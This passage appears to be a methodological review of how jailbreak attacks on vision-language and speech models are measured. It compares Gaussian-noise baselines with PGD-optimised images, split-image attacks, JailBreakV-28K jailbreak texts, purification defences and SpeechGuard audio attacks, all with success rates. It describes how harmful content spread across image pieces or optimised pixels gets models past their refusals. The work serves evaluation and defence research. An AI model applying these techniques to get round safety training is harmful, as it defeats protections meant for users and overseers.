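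Rashid and Dasu criticize earlier researchers' choice of models. Their criticism shows that success between models with a shared encoder can't establish transfer across different encoders, but it doesn't measure how often such transfer fails.

Their own basic attack uses no gradients. It cuts a harmful picture into pieces and gives the model the pieces as separate images, with the whole picture as the baseline. On 1,000 items from a jailbreak test set, three equal pieces raised the success rate on every model:

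| Model | Whole picture | Three equal pieces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.8% | 62.9% |

This baseline suits the claim well because the whole picture and the pieces contain the same pixels. Reordering the pieces brought the success rate close to zero, so receiving several images at once isn't enough to cause the effect. A filter that rejoined the pieces before the model saw them also removed most of the effect.

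In another experiment on Llama 4 Scout, Rashid and Dasu always used three pieces but varied how the harmful content was spread among them. The probability of refusal was about 83% when one piece held all of it and about 44% when all three shared it. The model could still describe the combined content in more than 90% of cases, so poor recognition doesn't explain the drop in refusals. A noise baseline would have been less useful here, because the claim is about how the content is divided, which the experiment varied directly.

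The study also includes a transfer attack, which optimises ordinary-looking photographs so that a model processes them like the pieces of a harmful picture. Rashid and Dasu report up to 44% higher transfer success than existing attacks. A comparison with other attacks shows which one works best, but the advantage will look large if the others barely work. To measure how many harmful answers the optimisation caused, an evaluator would need to know how often each target model gives harmful answers to the same requests with the original photographs. Results from the whole harmful pictures can't replace this baseline, because those pictures were not the starting images.

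## Gaussian noise and optimised images on the same toxicity test

Qi and colleagues compared their optimised panda images with the original image but not with a noisy one. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, measuring how often a model gave toxic answers with a clean image, the same image with Gaussian noise added, and an optimised version. On MiniGPT-4, noise raised the share of toxic answers from 34.8% to 44.1%, and an optimised image with a perturbation budget of 32/255 raised it to 59.4%. Noise alone therefore produced part of the increase that an attack success rate would credit to the attack.

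### Seven models with clean and noisy pictures

Wang and colleagues took the text from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations, and used 1,200 of the harder ones. The Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated each answer from 0 to 1 on six attributes, such as profanity, threats and attacks on someone's identity. An answer counted as a failure if any score exceeded 0.5.

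The main paper reports tests of three models, and an appendix adds four newer ones. All seven are open models from 2023 to early 2025. The last column of the table shows each rise divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference from chance alone.

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Rise in points | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% | 44.1% | 9.3 | 4.7 |
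| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9% | 51.5% | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% | 57.2% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Ivy-VLM-3B | 29.9% | 35.5% | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% | 39.3% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 57.7% | 60.1% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 45.4% | 46.4% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The strength of the noise is slightly uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe the test as using σ = 0.1 on a 0–1 scale (25.5/255), but a later table gives 30/255 for the same 44.1% result on MiniGPT-4. The noise for the four newer models was 30/255.

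For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With LLaVA's rates and n = 1,200, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, so a rise of 2.4 points could easily be chance. By the usual threshold of about two standard errors, the rise is significant on four of the seven models, though noise may still affect the other three. The rate rose on all seven, which would have a 1 in 128 chance of happening if noise had no effect and the results were independent.

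The calculation is probably too cautious, because each rate is an average over three runs. Counting the runs as 3,600 independent answers would put LLaVA's rise at 2.1 standard errors. But the conference supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* gives contradictory settings for the runs: a temperature of 1, at which a model picks its words partly at random, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word. If the decoding was greedy, the three runs would give identical answers and the extra runs would add no information.

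Stronger noise made the effect visible on some models. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rate barely changed between σ = 30/255 and 50/255 but rose to 46.1% at 70/255, 9.3 points above the clean rate. An evaluator who stopped at 50/255 might have called this model robust to noise. Llama 3.2 Vision reached only 48.5% at 70/255, which is still within the range of chance.

The noise also lowered scores on MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding, by 5.5 points on InternVL2, 2.7 on MiniGPT-4 and 1.7 on LLaVA. LLaVA changed least on both tests. This is consistent with the noise disrupting the input in general rather than exposing a specific weakness in the models' safety training, but three models are too few to tell.

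### What paired results would add

The standard error above treats the clean and noisy answers as if they came from two unrelated sets of prompts. In fact, every prompt appeared with both pictures. A paired test uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If b prompts became toxic with noise and c stopped being toxic, the rise in standard errors is about

(b − c) / √(b + c)

LLaVA's 2.4-point rise is a net change of 29 of the 1,200 prompts. If 29 became toxic and none changed back, the rise would be 5.4 standard errors and clearly real. If 305 became toxic and 276 stopped being toxic, the rise would be 1.2 standard errors. It passes the usual significance threshold if fewer than about 220 prompts changed in either direction. Wang and colleagues publish only the totals, so readers can't tell how many changed.

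Running the clean image twice would also help. When a model samples its words at random, some prompts change outcome even with the same image, and a second run would show how many.

Neither test accounts for the choice of picture or noise pattern. The study seems to have used one picture for all 1,200 prompts, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many noise patterns they drew. If they drew only one, the 44.1% rate applies to a single noisy picture, and another pattern of the same strength might give a different rate. Using 20 patterns with 60 prompts each would require the same number of answers and show how much the rate varies between patterns.

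In the MiniGPT-4 results, the clean and attacked rates are reported with a margin, such as ±1.6, but the noise rate isn't. Perhaps the clean and attacked rates are from Qi and colleagues' earlier runs. If so, the scoring service may have changed between the two sets of runs, which could account for part of the 9.3 points. A new clean run alongside the noisy one would rule out this explanation.

### Noise and attacks by size

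Noise of σ = 30/255 and an attack with a budget of 32/255 differ in size despite their similar labels. The supplement reports the standard deviation of the changes in the optimised images, which allows a fair comparison. The table gives all sizes in grey levels, with noise sizes taken before clipping.

| Image given to MiniGPT-4 | Standard deviation of the change | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 34.8% |
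| Noise, σ = 15/255 | 15 | 38.5% |
| Noise, σ = 30/255 | 30 | 44.1% |
| Noise, σ = 50/255 | 50 | 46.3% |
| Noise, σ = 75/255 | 75 | 44.1% |
| PGD, budget 16/255 | 10.1 | 53.6% |
| PGD, budget 32/255 | 20.5 | 59.4% |
| PGD, budget 64/255 | 38.9 | 67.2% |

Noise of 30/255 has at least 1.9 times the L2 size of the weakest attack based on the budgets, and 3.0 times based on the measured sizes. Yet the noise produced 9.5 points fewer toxic answers, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the attack's advantage.

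At 32/255, where the labelled sizes of the noise and the attack are closest, the noise added 9.3 points and the attack added 24.6, so the noise had 38% of the attack's effect. The noise was about 1.5 times as large as the attack. Clipping could have narrowed that gap in size but not reversed it. Even if every colour value had been fully dark or fully bright, clipping would have removed half the noise's squared size and left 21.2 grey levels, against the attack's 20.5. If σ had been 0.1, the noise would still have been larger than the attack unless roughly 70% or more of the colour values were at or very near these extremes.

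The comparison at 64/255 is less well controlled because the attack was larger than the noise, which was 30/255. Some of the 23.1-point gap between them may therefore be due to size. Noise of 50/255 is a better match for this attack, and the gap was still 20.9 points.

The pattern across the levels is stronger evidence than any single pair. Toxic answers increased with the attack's budget, but under noise their rate levelled off at around 45%. The fall from 46.3% to 44.1% at the highest noise level may be chance. No noise level came within 7 points of the weakest attack, though the largest noise was more than seven times the size of that attack. On this picture, an evaluator couldn't have reproduced the attack by adding more noise.

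Uniform noise within the same budget would have been an even simpler control. Its standard deviation is 58% of the budget, close to the 61% to 64% for the changes in the optimised images, so it would have nearly matched the attack in both norms, without the large outlying changes of Gaussian noise.

### Noise produced profanity but few identity attacks

What the models wrote differed in a way that the total failure rate does not show, and two of the six attributes illustrate this well. Each cell gives the rates with the clean picture, the noisy picture and the PGD image at 32/255.

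| Model | Identity attacks | Profanity |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 2.7%, 3.6%, 14.6% | 25.1%, 31.2%, 39.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 5.7%, 4.8%, 16.6% | 46.8%, 48.1%, 51.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 4.1%, 4.5%, 21.1% | 40.2%, 45.9%, 49.2% |

Gaussian noise changed the rate of identity attacks by less than one point on every model, while the optimised images raised it by 11 to 17 points. Their effects on profanity were much closer. On InternVL2, noise raised the profanity rate by 5.7 points and the optimised images raised it by 9.0.

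Qi and colleagues optimised their image on derogatory sentences, which should favour identity attacks in particular. The contrast with noise is therefore better evidence that the pattern has a specific effect than the rise in compliance across topics in their own study, which noise might also have caused. It also suggests that evaluators can tell an attack from a disturbance with a much smaller sample if they score the targeted kind of output separately.

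Wang and colleagues state that the images for MiniGPT-4 were optimised on MiniGPT-4. For LLaVA and InternVL2, they say only that they followed Qi and colleagues' method. If they had reused the MiniGPT-4 images, the results for these two models would measure transfer, which Schaeffer and colleagues rarely found between different models. The large rise in identity attacks for both models suggests that each had its own image.

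### Removing one effect at a time

If noise and the optimised pattern act in partly different ways, it should be possible to remove one effect and leave the other. Wang and colleagues tried to remove each effect separately, although their aim was to build a defence.

They first collected 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones and trained the models on them, adding Gaussian noise with a σ between 0.01 and 0.15 to the images with a probability of 70%. The training adjusted the vision encoder and, in MiniGPT-4, the projection. It took about three hours on one GPU.

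Their other method, DiffPure, cleans the image before it reaches the model. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. DiffPure adds a little Gaussian noise to the attacked image, which masks some of the attack's fine pattern, and the network then removes the noise. The table shows DiffPure with 50 of these steps on an image attacked with a PGD budget of 32/255.

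| MiniGPT-4 | Clean | Noise | PGD | PGD, then purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 44.1% | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| After training on noisy images | 16.0% | 16.5% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

After the training, noise added half a point, but PGD still added 37.7 points, more than on the original model. A model can therefore become resistant to random noise while remaining highly vulnerable to optimised images, and testing this model only with noise would have missed almost all of that vulnerability.

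On the original model, purification removed 13.9 of the 24.6 points that the attack had added, leaving a rate close to that of plain noise. The rate after purification was nearly the same for the other budgets, at 45.0% for 16/255 and 44.5% for 64/255. Identity attacks, which noise had not increased, fell from 14.6% to 2.6%, about the clean level.

#### Gaps in the two experiments

The training changed both the safety examples and the noise. Wang and colleagues report no run with the same examples but without noise, so the effect of the noise can't be isolated. Their nearest comparison is VLGuard, an older set of safety examples used without noise. Training InternVL2 on VLGuard lowered its clean rate to 27.7%, but noise in the test raised it to 39.9%. After training with the new examples and noise, the clean rate was 29.9% and the rate under test noise was 34.5%. The noise in training probably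 helped, since the gap shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6, though the different examples may have contributed.

VLGuard safety training cut InternVL2's rate of toxic answers by 22.8 percentage points on clean pictures. On noisy pictures the rate fell from 57.2% to 39.9%, a drop of 17.3 points, which is about a quarter less. Testing safety training only on clean pictures can therefore overstate its benefit.

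The attacks on the retrained models may also not have been as strong as possible. On the retrained InternVL2, PGD produced 72.5% toxic answers at 16/255 but only 57.3% at 64/255, which suggests that the larger attack missed images that would have worked. The 57.3% figure therefore understates what an attacker with that budget could achieve. The drop could occur without a programming error, because the attack optimises the probability of certain sentences, not the toxicity score.

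The purification test lacks a control in which a clean picture goes through the same process. The process shrinks the picture to 256 × 256 pixels and enlarges it again, which could raise the rate by itself. Wang and colleagues did purify a noisy picture and got 44.3%, but the noise without purification had given 44.1%.

They conclude that purification turns the attack into something like Gaussian noise. Their main evidence is that the remaining changes follow a normal curve much more closely after purification. But a distribution shows only how often each size of change occurs, not where in the picture. Shuffling an optimised perturbation destroys its pattern without changing its distribution, and a perturbation whose values fit a normal curve perfectly could still follow the gradient. A comparison of the encoder's outputs supports their conclusion better, because the outputs for purified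 images were closer to those for noisy images than the outputs for attacked images were.

However, the size of the remaining changes doesn't quite fit. After purification of the 16/255 image, they had a standard deviation of about 7 grey levels. Plain noise of 15 grey levels gave 38.5% toxic answers, so noise of 7 should have given less, but the purified image gave 45.0%. Purifying for 100 steps instead of 50 lowered the rate to 37.6%, which would be odd if purification itself caused the excess. Some of the attack's effect may have survived the shorter treatment, even though the identity attacks had gone.

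With both methods together, the rate under attack was 13.6%, slightly below the clean rate of the retrained model. Wang and colleagues don't describe an attack that accounts for the purification step, so this figure doesn't cover an attacker who knows about the defence.

### UniGuard's case against testing noise

*UNIGUARD* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) called random noise a "relatively trivial" attack and left it out of its main experiments. Its defence adds a protective perturbation to every image and a protective phrase to every prompt. With this defence, 12.43% of answers were toxic under random noise and 25.17% under images optimised with no limit on the size of the adversarial perturbation. The paper concluded that the optimised images were the harder test and concentrated on those.

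This is a sensible priority for a defence, which has to hold against the worst image an attacker can make, and Wang and colleagues' results also show that noise is the weaker attack. But noise can still be a necessary control, and Oh and colleagues measured it only with the defence switched on. Without the defence, 81.61% of LLaVA-1.5's answers to optimised images were toxic, and there is no matching figure for noise.

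The 12.43% is also hard to interpret without a clean rate under the same defence. Noise had almost no effect if that rate was 12%, but if it was 3%, noise added about 9 points, compared with 22 for the optimised images. The perturbations also differ in size, because an attack without a budget can change the picture completely.

A clean rate from another study can't replace the missing baseline, because a baseline can only be subtracted from an attack rate measured under the same conditions. Oh and colleagues found that blurring the optimised images lowered LLaVA's rate to 39.03%, while Wang and colleagues measured 57.7% on LLaVA with a clean picture. Comparing these figures would make the blurred attack appear safer than no attack, but the two studies used different sampling temperatures and probably differed in other settings.

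### Adding noise to an attacked image

Besides using noise in place of an attack, an evaluator can add noise to an image that already contains one and check whether the failure disappears. The idea is that noise should easily disrupt a finely tuned pattern but not remove the effect of a general disturbance.

This reasoning fails for a linear model. In the three-pixel example, the FGSM step raised the score to 0.06, just enough for the model to comply. Because the score was so close to zero, adding coin-toss noise of ±16 to the attacked image makes the model refuse again in three of eight cases. In the linear example with a 224 × 224 image, FGSM raised the score by 120, while noise of the same size moved it by about 0.4. Noise would almost never undo that attack, even though the attack came entirely from a gradient.

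Noise can undo a strong attack only if the loss curves around the attacked image. The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* contains the relevant approximation, which it applies to clean images. On average, Gaussian noise changes the loss by

(σ²/2) · (the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions)

An optimised image lies near a low point of the loss, where the curvatures are mostly positive, so adding noise should raise the loss and weaken the attack. For a linear score, the curvatures sum to zero. The reverse test therefore measures how narrow the low point is. Many attacks have a narrow low point, but an attack doesn't need one to work.

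#### Weak noise and strong noise on CLIP

The strength of the added noise can reverse the result. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) added noise to clean and attacked photographs and measured how far the output of CLIP's image encoder moved, a distance they called the drift. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255.

Under weak noise, attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones, so an evaluator who expected attacked images to drift more would have picked out the clean ones. Under strong noise, attacked images drifted much further than clean ones. Malik and colleagues' explanation is that the attacked image is trapped in a small region of the encoder's output space, and only strong noise pushes it out. They found the same reversal with uniform noise, Gaussian noise and changes such as altered colours or cropping.

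The accuracies, averaged over eight datasets, show how completely strong noise can undo an attack. The noise is uniform, up to 48/255, which is twelve times the attack's budget. The clean accuracy with noise follows from the average Malik and colleagues report.

| CLIP's accuracy | No added noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1% | about 65.5% |
| Attacked images | 0.01% | 60.5% |

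Noise alone lowered the score on clean images by about 10.6 points. With noise added to both, attacked images scored only about 5 points below clean ones, compared with 76 points before noise was added. Comparing 60.5% with 76.1% could suggest that a fifth of the attack's damage had survived, but that gap includes the effect of the noise itself.

Malik and colleagues added the defensive noise only to images with a large drift, which left 90.34% of clean images untouched. They also put the same drift check before Xing and colleagues' defence, which originally used weak noise to decide which images to treat. Clean accuracy rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on attacked images hardly changed. They had chosen the drift threshold on the same eight datasets, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, but the average of clean and attacked accuracy also improved on ImageNet,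 a larger collection of photographs.

#### SmoothGuard on models that write answers

*SmoothGuard* applies a similar idea to VLMs that write free text. It gives the model the original image and nine noisy copies, groups the ten answers into two clusters by meaning, and returns a typical answer from the larger cluster. With one optimised image and a set of unsafe requests, noise of σ = 0.1 lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 41.4% to 23.5%. In a separate test on a subset of the requests, the rate fell as σ increased to 0.30 and then levelled off.

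Grouping the answers by majority vote may account for much of the fall in harmful answers, although the result looks like a successful reverse test. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time to every request, with or without noise. A majority of ten independent answers would then be harmful in about 17% of cases, or 27% if half the ties count as harmful. Voting alone could produce a fall of the observed size. Real requests vary, and voting doesn't help with those that nearly always get a harmful answer, so the share of the fall due to voting is unknown. Grouping ten answers to the original attacked image in the same way would measure that share.

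On Qwen2.5-VL, the rate fell from 3.5% to 1.8%, which is consistent with 22 harmful answers out of 833 before and 10 after. The optimised image had little effect on this model even without noise, so noise had little to remove. The study reports no rate for a clean image, so it is unclear whether the remaining 23.5% on LLaVA came from the attack.

#### What a lost effect proves

If an effect disappears under noise, it depended on image details that the noise disturbed. This doesn't prove that those details came from gradient optimisation, because a photograph with an instruction in small print would also lose its effect once noise made the letters unreadable.

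The right baseline for an optimised image with added noise is always a clean image with the same noise. On MiniGPT-4, noise alone raises the toxicity rate from 34.8% to about 44%, so if noise completely destroyed the optimised pattern, the rate should settle near 44%. An evaluator who used the rate for clean images without noise as the baseline would wrongly report that about 9 points of the attack had survived.

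An effect that persists under noise proves even less. Malik and colleagues found hardly any difference in drift between clean and attacked images in versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks, and adding noise brought no clear gain in accuracy. Yet one of these models, FARE, was right on only 25.86% of attacked images, so many attacks had evidently worked, and strong noise neither revealed nor removed them. An attacker can also try to make an attack survive noise by optimising the image to work under random changes, much as UltraBreak did with shifts and rotations. Malik and colleagues made all their attacks against plain CLIP, so their results don't show how well the gate would detect such an image.

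## Noise, blank and ordinary pictures beside the same jailbreak text

In the toxicity tests, evaluators added noise to an existing picture. They can also replace the whole picture with noise and leave the text unchanged. Budgets and norms don't apply in that case, because there is no original picture to stay close to. Replacing the picture tests only whether it matters at all. This is useful when the text is itself an attack, because a jailbreak text may get a harmful answer whatever picture comes with it.

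### JailBreakV-28K

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV*, tested whether texts that jailbreak language models also work on VLMs. They applied known text attacks to 2,000 harmful requests, which produced 89,940 jailbreak texts. They ran every text on eight language models and kept the 5,000 that jailbroke the most models. The benchmark pairs each of these texts with four pictures, for a total of 20,000 pairs: a blank one, random noise, a photograph, and a picture that an image generator made from the text's keywords. The other 8,000 items are image attacks, in which the picture shows the harmful request in writing, a related scene, or both.

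The texts come in three types. Template texts (T) put the unchanged request into a ready-made jailbreak prompt or attach a string found by a gradient search. Persuasive texts (P) reword the request with a persuasion technique, and logic texts (L) hide it behind indirect wording or a fictional case. Judging by the published percentages, there are 4,584 template texts, 342 persuasive texts and 74 logic texts.

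On ten open VLMs from 2023 and early 2024, the average success rate of the jailbreak texts was 54.3% with photographs, 56.8% with noise, 57.3% with blank pictures and 57.6% with generated pictures. Luo and colleagues conclude that the texts work "regardless of the image input". This is true on average, but the picture changed the success rate on some models. Qwen-VL-Chat complied with 36.8% of the texts beside a photograph and 45.6% beside a blank picture, a gap of about nine standard errors. On InstructBLIP-7B, persuasive texts succeeded 32.7% of the time with photographs and 53.5% with noise.

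The selection of texts also limits what the benchmark can show. All 5,000 had already worked well without any picture, so a picture had less room to improve their results. Luo and colleagues conclude that text attacks are more effective than image attacks, but they describe no similar selection for the image attacks. They also used the same automatic judge, Llama Guard, to choose the texts and to score the final results, so any text whose answers it tends to flag wrongly had an advantage at both stages.

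The study's runs without pictures used the underlying language models instead of the VLMs. Vicuna-7B, the language model listed for both LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, complied with 92.7% of the texts. With blank pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 59.9% and InstructBLIP-7B with 27.3%. The drop may come from the presence of a picture, from the training that turned Vicuna into a VLM, or from the prompt format. Running the VLMs without a picture would isolate the picture's effect.

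### Qwen3-VL-8B

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, used the same texts and picture types to test a defence on newer models. These are the success rates on Qwen3-VL-8B without the defence:

| Type of text | Noise | Generated | Natural | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template (T) | 54.74% | 51.13% | 56.87% | 48.32% |
| Persuasive (P) | 2.33% | 1.46% | 2.63% | 1.46% |
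| Logic (L) | 2.70% | 0% | 1.35% | 2.77% |

Template texts averaged 52.8% across the four pictures, and the other two types of text averaged 2.0% and 1.7%. The type of text therefore changed the rate by about 51 points, compared with at most 8.6 points for the type of picture.

Every text appears with all four pictures, so differences between pictures can't come from the texts. But the three types of text may not contain the same harmful requests, so some of the 51 points may reflect easier requests in the template group.

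The 8.6-point difference between natural and blank pictures is probably not due to chance either. If the test used all 4,584 template texts, the standard error is about one point. The true uncertainty is larger, because the texts use only 78 templates, and those that share a template may succeed or fail together.

The average over text types is also easy to misread, because the study's overall rate of 18.81% for Qwen3-VL-8B counts all twelve cells equally. Weighted by the apparent number of texts, the rate is about 48.5%. The undefended model also seems to have had some protection, since the study describes a system prompt for all models with a list of forbidden subjects and an instruction to refuse them.

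On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the picture mattered even less for template texts, with rates between 80.8% and 82.5%. DeepSeek-VL-7B is an exception, as its rate on template texts was 24.23% with noise, 37.13% with natural pictures, 47.93% with blank ones and 48.65% with generated ones. An evaluator who tested this model only with noise would have measured about half the rate found with a blank picture.

#### Effects credited to the picture

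*Risk Awareness Injection* describes generated pictures with template texts as a challenging case, in which visual distortions often get past a model's safeguards. On undefended LLaVA-1.6, generated pictures had the lowest rate of the four, and on Qwen3-VL-8B they ranked third. The high rates in this column come mostly from the template texts, which are about as effective beside a blank picture.

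The defence looks for image vectors that resemble words such as "violence" or "fraud" and strengthens the resemblance, leaving the text vectors alone. The proposed explanation is that this helps the model detect risks in the picture. But the defence also cut the success rate of template texts on Qwen3-VL-8B from 48.32% to 8.19% when the pictures were blank and contained no risks to detect. The added vectors may instead make the model more likely to treat the text as harmful, which would still be useful but is a different mechanism from the one described. Adding the same vectors to randomly chosen parts of the image would test whether finding the risky parts matters.

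### Running the texts without a picture

Comparing four pictures can't show what happens with none. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, include that condition. Their benchmark puts 272 harmful requests into six kinds of framing, such as a story or an academic analysis, and combines them with pictures related to the request. A separate comparison adds the controls:

| Picture | Success rate |
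|---|---|
| None | 34.77% |
| Natural | 35.49% |
| Noise | 35.53% |
| Blank | 36.96% |
| Dangerous scene | 43.22% |
| Professional role | 43.60% |
| Work scene for the task | 44.87% |
| Identity credential | 45.24% |
| Authorisation document | 47.73% |

Adding a noise picture raised the rate by less than one percentage point, while adding a document that seemed to authorise the request raised it by 13. JailBreakV-28K's noise and blank pictures can therefore show that a text works on its own, but not that pictures are harmless. *JailBreakV*'s generated pictures were related to the text but still had little effect, perhaps because its texts were already strong.

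The "none" row may include some images. Each model gave 3,264 answers, which equals 272 requests times six framings times two ways of giving the instruction, and one of those ways prints the instruction in an image. The averages also hide differences between models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's relatively high rate without any picture.

*MMJailBench* also avoids the main weakness of the text comparison on Qwen3-VL-8B, because it uses the same requests in every framing. On all 16 models in the main test, the rate varied more between framings than between the five kinds of related picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it varied by 90.8 points across framings and 3.4 across pictures. The two ranges were most evenly balanced for Qwen3-VL-8B, at 15.6 and 6.5 points. These results support the inference from the JailBreakV texts, though the size of the gap depends heavily on which texts and pictures the evaluator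 chooses.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) blends harmful generated pictures with Gaussian noise at four strengths, the strongest being pure noise. The paper reports that jailbreaks succeed more often when the harmful content is more visible and when the picture matches the text more closely. The design uses noise both to disturb a picture, in the weaker blends, and to replace it, in the strongest.

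#### When the picture contains part of the request

Removing a picture is a fair control only if the remaining text still contains the full request. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, therefore replaced each picture with a caption that kept roughly the same meaning. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe captioned requests using the internal activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. When they applied it to the versions with pictures, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. Since the captions preserved most of the content, the change from words to pixels probably explains much of this error.

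Matched text versions of an attack can also show that a picture isn't needed. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) tested a coded request in a visual and a textual form. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the visual form in 40.9% of cases and the textual form in 10.7%. On Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B, the textual form worked just as well as the visual one, so testing only the visual form would have suggested a weakness to images that these two models may not have.

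### Repeated answers

Neither set of JailBreakV results includes a measure of how much the rates vary between runs. For their main comparisons in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers to each of 313 requests. Each picture is a grid of twelve tiles. Three tiles show parts of the harmful request, and the other nine contain noise, unrelated photographs or generated scenes related to the request. The accompanying instruction is always the same.

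With one answer per request, the jailbreak's success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B was 19% with noise tiles, 24% with unrelated photographs and 29% with related scenes. With three answers per request, the rates with noise and photographs differed by only 0.2 points (p = 0.85), while the rate with related scenes was 9.3 points higher than with photographs. The steady rise in the single-answer results was therefore misleading. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 10 points, so photographs may still have a small effect.

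To check whether relevance caused the effect, Chen and colleagues paired each request with scenes made for a different request. This kept the tiles' origin, file size and level of detail the same, but the rate fell by 11.9 points. They found no significant effect of this kind on the other four models in the main test.

They also ran plain harmful requests on GPT-4o, where the rate was 1.3% without a picture, 0.0% with a harmless unrelated picture and 28.4% with an attack grid. The picture clearly mattered, but part of its content was text. On Gemma 3 4B, two grids that differed in padding and borders had rates of 60% and 41% in a test with one answer per request. A noise or blank control should therefore have the same layout as the attack picture.

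### Separating the text from an optimised image

JailBreakV-28K contains no optimised picture beside its 5,000 texts, so it can't show what gradient optimisation would add. The smallest design that can do so has four conditions. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Noise picture | Optimised picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | 4% | 10% |
| **Jailbreak text** | 52% | 58% |

The optimised picture adds only 6 points with either text, while the jailbreak text adds 48 with either picture. Researchers who reported only the first and last cells would see a rise from 4% to 58% and might call it a weakness to adversarial images.

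A defence paper can make the same mistake. Suppose a filter recognises jailbreak templates and lowers the second row to 6% and 12%. The optimised picture still adds 6 points, as it did before, so the filter has not reduced its effect. If the paper reports only that the full attack's success rate fell from 58% to 12%, readers could conclude that the filter protects against optimised images.

The two effects are not necessarily additive. If the rates were 4% and 6% in the first row and 10% and 50% in the second, the picture would raise the rate by 2 points for a plain request and by 40 points for a jailbreak text, so there would be no single "effect of the image" to report. The 38-point difference between those gains measures how much the picture and the text reinforce each other.

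*PolyJailbreak* (2025) comes close to this design. It compares plain requests, optimised texts, plain requests with optimised images, and optimised texts with optimised images on eight models. The full combination always scored highest, which the paper attributes to synergy. But the combination also scores highest in the invented table above, where the picture and the text don't reinforce each other. Synergy requires the image to add more to the optimised text than to the plain request. The text-only conditions contain no noise picture, so the optimised image's measured effect includes any effect of simply having a picture.

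In *Align is not Enough* (2025), removing the optimisation of either the image or the text lowered the attack's success rate, by an amount that varied by model. LLaVA-7B was particularly sensitive to losing the optimised image, so the text alone can't explain the full attack's success on a model like this.

*DIVA* (2026) includes a noise control for its attack on VLMs that generate text by diffusion, refining many words at once. It builds a composite picture containing the harmful request, then adds random noise, a shuffled copy of the optimised perturbation, or the perturbation itself. Random noise within the same perturbation budget produced only a small part of the attack's gain. The shuffled copy did better, and the intact perturbation did best.

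Comparing the shuffled and intact versions isolates the effect of how the pixel changes are arranged. The difference between noise and the shuffled version is harder to interpret. *DIVA* attributes it to the values the optimisation chose, but if the noise was uniform, the shuffled copy probably also had a larger L2 norm. The paper also acknowledges that the wording and the image changed together between the plain request and the composite picture. The experiment therefore can't separate their contributions to that part of the gain, and a pixel-noise control doesn't solve this.

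## Speech and text: when repeated random changes break refusals

A test with a single noise image draws the noise once, but in tests of speech and text, evaluators often draw it several times and count a request as jailbroken if any draw leads to a harmful answer. This rate can be high even if the noise has no effect, because the model has several chances to fail.

### SpeechGuard

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested speech-language models, which take audio as input and answer in text. They collected 360 recordings of people reading harmful questions aloud. They ran the PGD attack without a budget for up to 100 steps. For the baseline, they added Gaussian noise to every audio sample at two strengths, three times each. A recording counted as jailbroken if any of the three answers was both unsafe and relevant to the question.

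The strength of the noise is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the speech / energy of the noise)

Energy is the squared L2 norm, so at 60 dB the noise's L2 norm is a thousandth of the speech's, and at 30 dB it is about a thirtieth. The table covers four models that the researchers built from two older open language models, Flan-T5-XL and Mistral-7B.

| Model | PGD | Noise at 30 dB | Noise at 60 dB |
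|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | 93.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| S-FlanT5, first trained on speech recognition | 95.2% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| S-Mistral | 96.6% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| S-Mistral-FT, with extra safety training | 97.0% | 7.3% | 5.0% |

The attacks' perturbations averaged 62 to 68 dB, so the 30 dB noise was about 40 to 80 times as large. The noise still caused far fewer failures, so perturbation size can't explain the attacks' advantage.

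The number of tries might explain why PGD succeeded more often than noise. PGD stopped at the first unsafe and relevant answer, so it could use up to 100 answers, while the noise had three. If the tries were independent, the noise's 7.3% success rate on S-Mistral-FT in three tries would become 92% in 100. But on the Mistral-based models, 80% of the successful PGD attacks needed fewer than 20 steps, so PGD had already succeeded on about 78% of the recordings for S-Mistral-FT by then. Noise with the same success rate per try as before would have reached at most 40% in 20 tries, so the gradient clearly mattered.

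Noise also stopped most of the attacks. When Peri and colleagues added 60 dB noise to the attacked recordings, the success rate fell from 90–94% to 3–8%. An attack that took stronger defensive noise into account still succeeded 68.2% of the time on one model, but its perturbation was about 300 times as large as without the defence.

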